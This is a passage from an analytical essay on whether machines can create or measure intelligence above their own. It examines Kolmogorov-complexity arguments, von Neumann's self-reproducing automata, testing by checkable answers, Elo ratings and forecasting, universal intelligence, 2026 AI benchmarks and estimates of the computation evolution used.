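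The theorem applies only to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, so it doesn't prove that no program can predict anything more complex than itself. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that begins with a billion random bits and continues with zeros forever. Another of Legg's results shows that a single small predictor can learn any sequence for which some program computes the *n*th bit in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps once *n* is large enough. The sequences that need a complex predictor take longer than that to compute. Legg calls them practically impossible to compute, and nobody needs to predict them to reach a goal.

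The small predictor is no use in practice either. It tries all programs of up to *n* bits and follows one that matches the sequence so far. After 100 bits, it has to run about 2<sup>101</sup> programs for 2<sup>101</sup> steps each, which is more than 10<sup>60</sup> steps for one guess. A useful predictor has to be much faster, which may well require it to be more complex.

Legg also concluded that, although very powerful predictors exist, a formal system of mathematics cannot prove that any particular program is one of them once *n* exceeds a limit of around 1,000. He expected the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental at some point. This is a problem for designers who want to prove in advance that their machine will work, but not for those who search and test.

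### More complexity without more ability

Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) disputes the assumption itself. He points out that absorbing random bits would raise your Kolmogorov complexity without teaching you any mathematics. He also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which life evolves, invents science and spreads across the galaxies. The civilisation and everything it learns have a complexity of about 400 bits, far less than that of the person who wrote the program. A single member of the civilisation can even have a higher complexity than the whole, because describing one member requires specifying where in that universe to look.

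Yudkowsky also considers a more technical version of the argument, based on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. In this version, a solver has to take in complexity from outside to get better, because a solver of complexity *N* can answer the question for all programs only up to a size of about *N*. But *N* is only an upper limit, and real solvers fall so far below it that they have plenty of room to improve without becoming more complex. Yudkowsky would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 states could solve the problem for all machines with up to 50.

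He does accept a ceiling, since a mind cut off from the world should never be able to work out Busy-Beaver(100), roughly the longest time a 100-state Turing machine can run before it stops. But he doubts that even our most distant descendants could do that, so this limit has no bearing on whether a machine can surpass people.

The imaginary civilisation needs unlimited computing power, so it is weak evidence about what real programs can do. Self-play is a better example. Suppose a self-play program takes up 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, including the rules of Go, the learning procedure and the starting value for its random-number generator. It trains a neural network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fill 100 megabytes. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is at most 800,000 bits plus a constant, about a thousandth of their length, because rerunning the program reproduces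 them. Raising the number of practice games from a single game to five million changes only a few characters of the program, but it might turn a network that would lose to a beginner into one that beats a champion.

Finzi and colleagues make the same point with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. Classical information theory appears to imply that AlphaZero's weights contain almost no information, and they think this clearly misses something. Similarly, if the whole search in the previous section's chess example ran inside one program with a fixed random seed, the 200 bits of selection would add nothing to Kolmogorov complexity, although the designer could not have specified those bits. If the random numbers came from a truly random source instead, the trained player could be more complex than the program that trained it, but it would play no better.

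### Time, memory and outside data

These results look strange because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time and memory. A chess program that follows every line of play to the end of the game would be short and would play perfectly, but it would need longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. By this measure it is much simpler than Deep Blue. A machine that slow does not reach any goals, so a measure that ignores time cannot be a measure of intelligence.

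Yampolskiy's own proof that a program cannot intentionally improve itself has the same weakness. The proof starts with a program that cannot solve some problem. If the program rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. This gives an argument for the "produce" half of Mahoney's claim that an agent able to "produce or test" a more intelligent agent would already be that smart. But the proof works only if "can solve" includes anything the program might eventually do by building something else. By that standard, parents can do whatever their children will learn to do. Yudkowsky dismisses this idea by joking that Einstein's mother must have been a very good physicist.

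Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity that takes computing time into account. They consider all programs that run within a given time limit and pick the one that minimizes the program's length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity. It represents the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from the data, and the rest looks like noise to that observer.

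By this measure, computation can create information. For example, in Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule updates a grid of cells, and shapes appear that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict the grid by applying the rule, but anyone else does better by also learning how the shapes behave, which is not part of the rule.

Not every computation helps, though. Finzi and colleagues prove that a realistic observer can learn almost nothing from the output of a secure random-number generator, if such generators exist. They also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the theorem guarantees only very slow growth, so the evidence for larger gains comes from experiments with neural networks. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the measure to language models that train on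 their own output. The data must be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model, so a closed system may stop improving long before it reaches any limit set by Kolmogorov complexity.

The bound rises when a system receives data from outside. If *d* is all the data that *p* receives, then K(*q*) ≤ K(*p*) + K(*d*) + *c*. A terabyte of data can raise the bound by as much as eight trillion bits. People take in data from outside, and the machines they build can too. So even if intelligence required complexity, the theorem would not rule out people building a machine smarter than themselves.

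Outside data also provide facts that a program cannot work out by thinking, such as the result of a coin toss in another room. Yudkowsky notes that looking at the stars tells you where you are in the universe, but hardly any mathematics that you could not have worked out with your eyes closed. How much a closed system loses therefore depends on its goal. A Go program can do without outside data, but a program that designs medicines needs data on what happens to patients.

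### The same argument on LessWrong

The argument later returned on Twitter, where a user called Anton defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world. He reasoned that a better predictor must express more of the world's complexity and so must be more complex itself. Since a program cannot output one more complex than itself, he concluded that recursive self-improvement is impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts this limit on programs but denies that better predictors are more complex. A short program can describe an ideal reasoner, although running it is a practical problem. A bad reasoner may need a very long description, because the description has to specify exactly how it goes wrong in each case.

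A commenter gave the example of two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measurements of the throw and draws straight lines between them. The other calculates the curve from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program needs less data and predicts better.

Other commenters tried to defend the argument by taking Anton to mean that the first program is the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. Any better predictor must then be at least as long, since a shorter one would have taken its place. This reasoning is valid, but it applies only to programs that can't be shortened without making their predictions worse. Another commenter replied that the first AI people write is very unlikely to be one of these, and its successor may not be either. Even a program that is as short as possible might improve itself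 while it runs, before it makes its prediction.

One commenter accepted both the bound and Legg's theorem, but thought they mattered less in the real world, where programs can find faster ways to make the same predictions or get better hardware. Another reduced Anton's argument to the claim that a machine can build only what it could already simulate, so building it gains nothing, and replied that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation. I find this the most useful way to put the disagreement, because it shows that Anton's conclusion depends on treating speed as irrelevant.

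### Von Neumann's threshold

In a 1948 lecture, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build something more complicated than itself. He imagined automata floating in a reservoir of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. Automaton A reads an instruction and builds whatever it describes. Automaton B copies instructions. A controller, C, makes A build the new machine and B copy the instruction, then puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instruction describes A, B and C together, the whole assembly reproduces itself. If it also describes another machine, F, the assembly builds F as well.

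F can be larger and more complicated than A, but it then needs a longer instruction. The construction is consistent with the Kolmogorov bound because the parent already carries a full description of F. A random change to the part of the instruction that describes F can add something new. The altered machine can still reproduce, passing the change on to its offspring.

Von Neumann outlined a proof that machines can reproduce themselves and build other machines. He also conjectured that complication is "probably degenerative" below some minimum level, so that automata can produce only simpler ones, while above it they can reproduce themselves or even build "higher entities". He had no rigorous definition of complication and did not say where the minimum lies. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) quotes his better-known remark,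 from a book published after his death, that the process can become "explosive" above a critical size.

*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved a version of the conjecture in a formal model. It gives each entity a "generation rank" and shows that offspring usually rank lower than their parents, but that a threshold exists. However, the rank measures the capacity to reproduce, which a machine can have without being intelligent.

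According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, von Neumann considered copying alone trivial because crystals do it, and wanted to know how complex a system must be to evolve by natural selection. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, adds that he required mutations that offspring could inherit. His threshold therefore differs from Kelly's, which a mind must pass before it can design a better mind. Von Neumann's machines do not need to understand what they build. However, most random changes to an instruction make the result worse, and his construction includes no way to tell which changes make it better.

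## Can people test for intelligence greater than their own?

Even if a machine can build something more capable than itself, someone has to tell the better successors from the worse ones. Premise 4 holds that nobody can do this above the human level. In a second post to SL4, on 20 June 2008, Mahoney looked for a way around this problem by considering tests that agents might use on their own offspring, and explained why each left him unsatisfied.

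He wanted a model in which the parent alone decides which of its children are fit. He admitted that this might be impossible in practice, because events beyond the parent's control can kill a child. He rejected simulations in which programmers cripple a capable agent and let its descendants recover. Such a model would count only if the crippled agents could tell that their offspring had lost the handicap, and even then the descendants would improve only to the original agent's level.

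He thought problems that are hard to solve but easy to check were more promising. His examples were factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes, finding some numbers in a list that add up to zero, writing a smaller program that outputs a given copy of Wikipedia, proving theorems and winning at chess. A parent that cannot do these things can still check whether its child has done them.

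Mahoney considered chess as a test. An agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself, and the two play after agreeing that the loser dies. After many rounds, the survivors should play very well. But a random change might produce a copy that ignores the agreement and kills its opponent after losing its queen. The agents also cannot improve once they play perfectly.

Factoring larger and larger numbers would avoid the ceiling, but his main objection was that choosing a set of hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People call it hard because many have tried and failed to find a fast method, so a machine that succeeds has shown only that it is slightly more intelligent than those who failed. A proof would not be enough either, because a hard type of problem has easy cases. Computer scientists suspect that no fast method can always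 find numbers in a list that add up to zero, but anyone can do it for the list −1, 1, 2, 3, 4.

His own first example counts against this. Anyone with a computer can multiply two random 1,000-digit primes, which produces a very hard factoring problem together with its answer. A faster method of factoring may be found one day, as he said, but a test that compares two candidates only needs problems that one solves and the other does not, and the results show which problems those are. Teachers rely on this when they drop exam questions that every pupil got right.

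In Mahoney's last model, parent and child make up problems for each other, and the loser dies. Mahoney accepted that the winner would on average be a little more intelligent, but believed that most children would be worse than their parents and that the test would be too weak to make up for it. More testing can solve that. Suppose one child in six is better than its parent, and the better of the two wins 60% of games. If a single game decides who survives, only 23% of the children that replace their parents are better, and the lineage will probably become less intelligent. If the majority of 101 games decides, the figure rises to about 91%.

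### Why IQ runs out

Mahoney was right in his first post that nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200, but the reason is how psychologists construct the scale. They give a test to a large sample, rank the results, and convert each rank into a position on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who outscores about 84% of the sample has an IQ of 115. If the bell curve holds all the way up, high scores become rare very quickly.

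| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

A sample of 2,000 people provides comparisons only up to an IQ of about 150. If all of the roughly eight billion people alive took the same test, the best result would correspond to an IQ of about 195. Finding one person with an IQ of 200 would require a population about nine times as large.

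An IQ is therefore a rank, and a rank means nothing without other people to compare. Another kind of measure might still work above the human range. A cheetah has no percentile among human sprinters, but a stopwatch can still measure its speed. It is harder to say whether intelligence can be measured in a similar way.

### Answers that anyone can check

To find the factors of 1,022,117 by trying one prime after another, you would have to rule out 168 primes before reaching 1,009, which divides it. To check the answer, you multiply 1,009 by 1,013 once. Each time the number gets two digits longer, the search takes roughly ten times as long, while the multiplication takes only slightly longer. Faster methods of factoring exist, but even with those, factoring a 2,000-digit number takes enormously longer than checking the answer.

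A formal proof has the same property, so mathematicians did not have to be as good as OpenAI's agents to accept the Navier–Stokes result. This property also deals with a question from Mahoney's second post. He pointed out that winning an election or making a blockbuster film depends on the judgement of large groups, who are collectively more intelligent than any one person, and asked how anyone could test for intelligence greater than that of all humanity. If everyone on Earth has failed to factor a number and a machine succeeds, one person with a computer can confirm the answer.

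Tests with an answer key do not reach as high, because someone had to know the answers first. A recent example is TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which the economist Alex Tabarrok describes in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026). A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the literature and computing tools, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. This is strong evidence that the system can match specialists across many specialities, which few physicists could do. But with a score already at 98%, a system twice as capable could gain at most two percentage points.

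Checking has two further limits. A machine that factors huge numbers may have one good algorithm and be useless at everything else, so a broad test needs many unrelated problems. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving, so someone still has to decide which problems matter.

### Contests

A contest needs only a referee who knows the rules. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess players use, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. If player A has rating *a* and player B has rating *b*, A's expected score per game is

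*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*b* − *a*)/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After each game, A's rating changes by a fixed number, say 20, times the difference between the actual score and *E*. A player with an expected score of 75% therefore gains 5 points for a win and drops 15 for a loss. If the player really does win three games out of four, the gains and losses cancel and the rating stays where it is.

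Solving the formula for *E* = 0.75 gives a gap of 400 × log<sub>10</sub>3, or about 191 points. If ten players are ranked so that each beats the one before 75% of the time, the nine gaps between them total about 1,720 points. An eleventh player would bring the total past 1,900, roughly the gap between a casual chess player and the world champion. The formula gives the tenth player odds of 3<sup>9</sup> to 1 against the first, or about one loss in 20,000 games.

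No player in the line has to understand the play of anyone above them, and the referee may be worse at the game than all ten. The scale can therefore extend far beyond the best human player, as it has in chess and Go.

However, the ratings compare only the players who took part. Suppose program A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. After enough games all three have the same rating, so the formula predicts an even match between any two of them, which is wrong for every pair. A program can also earn a high rating by exploiting a weakness that all its rivals share, then lose to a newcomer that lacks that weakness. Each contest measures skill at that contest, and contests with clear rules cover only a small part of what intelligence is used for. Debates and design competitions also have winners, but the referee has to judge quality, which brings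 back the original problem.

### Outcomes in the world

Forecasting is a more everyday example. Forecasters state the probability of an event, such as a change in interest rates by a given date, and their forecasts are then compared with what happened. The people who write the questions do not need to know the answers or be good at forecasting.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best AI forecasting bots has done against a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that each forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 1 point means giving that outcome about 1% more probability than the other side did, such as 50.5% instead of 50%. A lead of 20 points is like giving it 61% instead of 50%.

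| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were still ahead in the summer of 2026, but if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. Among individuals, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was leading and AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not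 compete with the best human forecasters. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another comparison called ForecastBench, reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, disagrees. In *Not So Fast* it says language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also says Metaculus's professional forecasters lead the models by a large margin, which was no longer true in 2026. Its better point is that the Metaculus questions are all short-term, so good results on them may not carry over to events years away.

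This method can measure forecasting skill above the human level. If the bots move ahead, their score turns positive, and it can keep rising even if nobody understands how they do it. But the results vary so much between questions that, judging from Wilson's figures, confirming a true lead of 0.26 points would take nearly 600 times as many questions. Chance also limits how high the score can go, since no forecaster, human or not, can do better than 50% on a fair coin.

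Outcomes can also mislead because a single one may favour the less intelligent candidate, so a score has to average over many situations. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter give an example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A man points to one $10 note after another and asks a player "Yes or no?" If the player answers yes, they keep the note. Any sensible player soon says yes every time, but on the thirteenth round anyone who says yes is shot. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

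### One score for everything?

Legg and Hutter used that idea to define a score for intelligence in general. They distilled the definitions of many psychologists into an informal one, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then made each part of it precise.

An agent, written π, takes actions. An environment, written μ, responds with observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Almost any game, test or problem fits this pattern. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

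The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter require that no environment pay out more than 1 in all. The universal intelligence of the agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An agent that earns 0.9 in a 10-bit environment and nothing in a 12-bit one gets 0.9/1,024, or about 0.00088, from the pair. An agent that earns 0.5 in the first and the full 1 in the second gets about 0.00073, so the formula ranks it lower on these two environments.

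Simple environments count for more because an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. IQ tests treat 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

This fitness function is not capped at the human level. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, far above any person's. So premise 4 is false if it means that nobody can write such a function down. But nobody can calculate it. To find K(μ), you would have to run every program shorter than the shortest one you know that produces the environment μ, and check whether any of them also produces it. Some of those programs never stop, and there is no general method for identifying them, so you could never be sure that you had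 finished. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

The score also depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language alters K by no more than a constant, which made little difference to the bound on what a program can output. But K is an exponent in this formula, so a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes this criticism and adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. An agent could therefore score very well but perform badly in complicated environments.

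*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Researchers can replace it with a computable measure. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), for instance, considers giving more weight to environments that a computer can generate quickly. But each replacement requires choosing which environments count, and different choices can rank the same two agents differently.

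François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, argued in 2017 that general intelligence does not exist. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems. For example, if you see two coin tosses and have to guess the third, any rule you use will be right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences, because each pair of tosses can be followed by either heads or tails.

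Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published. The theorem counts all possible sequences equally, and the real world does not. In a world where every sequence was equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would tell you nothing about the next toss. In ours it tells you a great deal. Yudkowsky compares several ways of predicting a coin:

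- A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% is perfect for one particular coin and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula, gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails it says about 67%. It learns the bias of any coin, and within a couple of hundred tosses it does nearly as well as the rule made for that coin.
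- A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only ever learn that a third of the tosses are heads.

Each of these does well in a wider range of situations than the one before it, and "more general" need not mean anything more than that. Chollet had written that human intelligence is specialised in being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that people, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon. The theorem also implies that a person does no better than a frog across all possible problems, so if it ruled out machines more intelligent than people, it would also rule out people more intelligent than frogs.

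In a later essay on superhuman AI, Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence consists of many separate abilities. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in other respects. Kelly expects machines to exceed us in many abilities, but no single machine to exceed us in all of them, just as no one machine can outdo an average person at every physical task.

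*Universal Intelligence* describes psychologist Charles Spearman's finding that people who reason well also tend to do well with language, spatial problems and patterns. Spearman called the shared factor behind these correlations *g*, for general intelligence. It makes a single number a fair summary of a person's abilities, but machines need not show the same correlations, since a program can play Go brilliantly and be unable to read.

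Kelly is probably right that no single scale covers every kind of mind, but his conclusion does not follow. If a machine did better than people at every ability they care about, it would be smarter than humans however one weighed those abilities. The comparison is unclear only if the machine does better at some and worse at others. Whether one machine can do better at all of them is a factual question that takes many separate tests to answer. Kelly's view also does not help the sceptics, because if general intelligence is not a single quantity, a designer does not need to measure it as one and can use a set of scores instead.

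### Measuring the machines of 2026

AI researchers use sets of scores, but the tests are becoming less useful. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% of the full set correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, using tools. At this rate the exam will soon stop distinguishing between the best systems. Like any answer key written by people, its key can also contain mistakes. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a flawless system will score 95%, and an otherwise flawless system that repeats the mistakes will score higher.

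METR tried to avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring tasks by how long they take people. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve to find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, regardless of how long the model itself needs.

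By early 2026 this measure was running out of hard tasks too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite contained few very long tasks, and METR had estimated the human time for many of those instead of measuring it. In November METR published results that included longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold each year.

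The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal percentage increases in the horizon can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

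Real work may be harder than any of these tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 27-hour horizon therefore may not mean that an AI can do any three days of a colleague's work.

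Like IQ, time horizons are limited by their dependence on a human comparison group. METR can measure a task of several days by paying people to do it, but a task of several years would cost far too much, and a task that no person can do has no human completion time. Time horizons can show a machine catching up with skilled people and passing them on speed or reliability, but not how far beyond them it has gone.

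The larger gap in measurement concerns judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November tests, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make both training and testing easier. These results are consistent with a real weakness in the models, but they come from tests that used people's opinions as the standard.

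Two studies of research judgement show how much depends on that standard. In the first, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), an AI system gets a research problem, designs a series of experiments and draws conclusions from the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every system, runs the experiments. The score depends on how much computing the system needs to reach a given result. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the eight tasks and used the best human attempt at each as the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Better choices of experiments led to better results for the same computing, so nobody had to recognise a good experiment on sight.

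Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI systems can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better before anyone has carried out either. They asked experienced researchers to score proposals from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. For the benchmark, they kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident in their preferences. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, chance can easily shift such a figure by five points, so the model did only slightly better than guessing, if at all.

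A model may score badly because it has worse judgement about research or because it has good reasons to disagree with the researchers, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. A machine with better judgement than every researcher would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong, so premise 4 is correct about this kind of test.

The same difficulty appears in social science. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Whether a study can answer its question is partly a technical matter, but the value of the question may not become clear for decades. When people disagree about two research proposals, funding both and comparing the findings would replace opinion with results. But each comparison would require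 two research projects, and people would still have to decide which findings mattered more.

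## How did evolution produce intelligence without a test for it, and can engineers do the same?

Nobody tested our ancestors for intelligence, but some of them left more offspring than others, and the traits they passed on became more common. Natural selection therefore works like a fitness function that scores only reproduction. If an inherited trait raises the number of surviving offspring by just 1%, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations.

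Intelligence spread where it helped animals survive or reproduce, but often it did not help. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that a better brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature. These drawbacks can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour. Where most animals die young, few live long enough to benefit from learning. The numbers of living things show how rarely intelligence has been the best way to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of at least 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, about 10<sup>19</sup> insects and fewer than 10<sup>10</sup> people.

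Even so, this process turned creatures without brains into humans, which is a problem for the sceptics' argument. For hundreds of millions of years, food shortages, predators and disease selected better brains over worse ones, though none of them had the intelligence that Mahoney thought a tester must have.

Evolution has produced intelligence only up to the human level, as a sceptic can point out. But we should not expect to find anything smarter on Earth, even if evolution could produce it. Shulman and Bostrom note that the first species to develop technology becomes the dominant tool-user and may prevent others from evolving into that role. Such a species probably has little more intelligence than technology requires.

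### From evolution to engineering

Evolution produced intelligence, but this does not show that the process is likely to succeed, that anyone would have the resources to repeat it, or that engineers could find a shorter route. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution can produce human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

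Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments. One, the argument from problem difficulty, holds that if blind evolution could find intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. They point out that this argument needs independent evidence that engineers are good enough at solving problems. Anyone who accepts premise 2 denies that engineers are good enough, so the argument has little force against sceptics.

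The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires much less of the engineers. They would run a computer search that applies as much selection as evolution did. Like any search, this gets around premise 2, but it works only if someone can pay for the computing.

### The cost of repeating evolution

In an evolutionary search, scoring the candidates usually takes far more computing than creating them. To score a brain, a computer has to simulate it while it develops, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimated the number of neurons in the world's animals. If each of the world's 10<sup>19</sup> insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, insects have 10<sup>24</sup> in total. They raised this tenfold, to 10<sup>25</sup>, to include other animals.

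The number of arithmetic operations needed to simulate a neuron depends on the model's level of detail. A simple model needs about 1,000 per second, and a very detailed one needs up to about 10<sup>10</sup>. A model that treats neurons in groups may need as few as one per second for each neuron. Over a billion years, these figures give a total of between 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations.

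Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second to finish the job in a year. Their inputs support the upper figure, but the lower one should be about 10<sup>34</sup>. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would increase the supercomputer's speed to only about 10<sup>31</sup>.

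Cotra (2020) made a later estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for "transformative AI". Cotra assumed that our average ancestor since the first neurons was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second. With 10<sup>21</sup> such creatures alive at any time, for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, the total is 10<sup>41</sup> operations, close to the low end of the range from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs.

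In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how many operations the energy Earth has received from the Sun could have powered at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain. Their upper limits are 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>40</sup>, slightly below Cotra's figure.

In *Natural Intelligence*, the physicists Lloyd and Reilly (2025) give a much larger estimate of 10<sup>50</sup> to 10<sup>52</sup> operations performed by life, but they count every chemical bond that living things form or break. Most of this is not thinking, since even in a human body the brain accounts for a few percent at most. They contrast this total with the 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits of data used to train language models, and suggest that it may be too soon to expect AI to match the sophistication of natural intelligence. But the first figure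 is an amount of processing and the second is an amount of data, so we can infer little from the comparison about how far behind AI is.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Repeating evolution would take 10<sup>41</sup>, or 200 trillion times as many. Epoch AI also finds that training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach 10<sup>41</sup> operations in about 20 years, but part of the growth comes from companies spending more on each run, and spending cannot keep rising that fast for so long. Newer models may have used more computing than Grok 4, but even ten times as much would bring the date forward by only 17 months.

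Engineers therefore cannot copy evolution step by step, but they may need far less computation than evolution used. On Cotra's figures, animal brains performed 10<sup>25</sup> operations every second, so Grok 4's training equals about 50 seconds of evolution. Cotra makes the same point with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training used less computation than one second of evolution, so on a strict comparison it should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. The comparison makes language models look more efficient than they are, because they learn from text that evolved brains wrote instead of starting from nothing.

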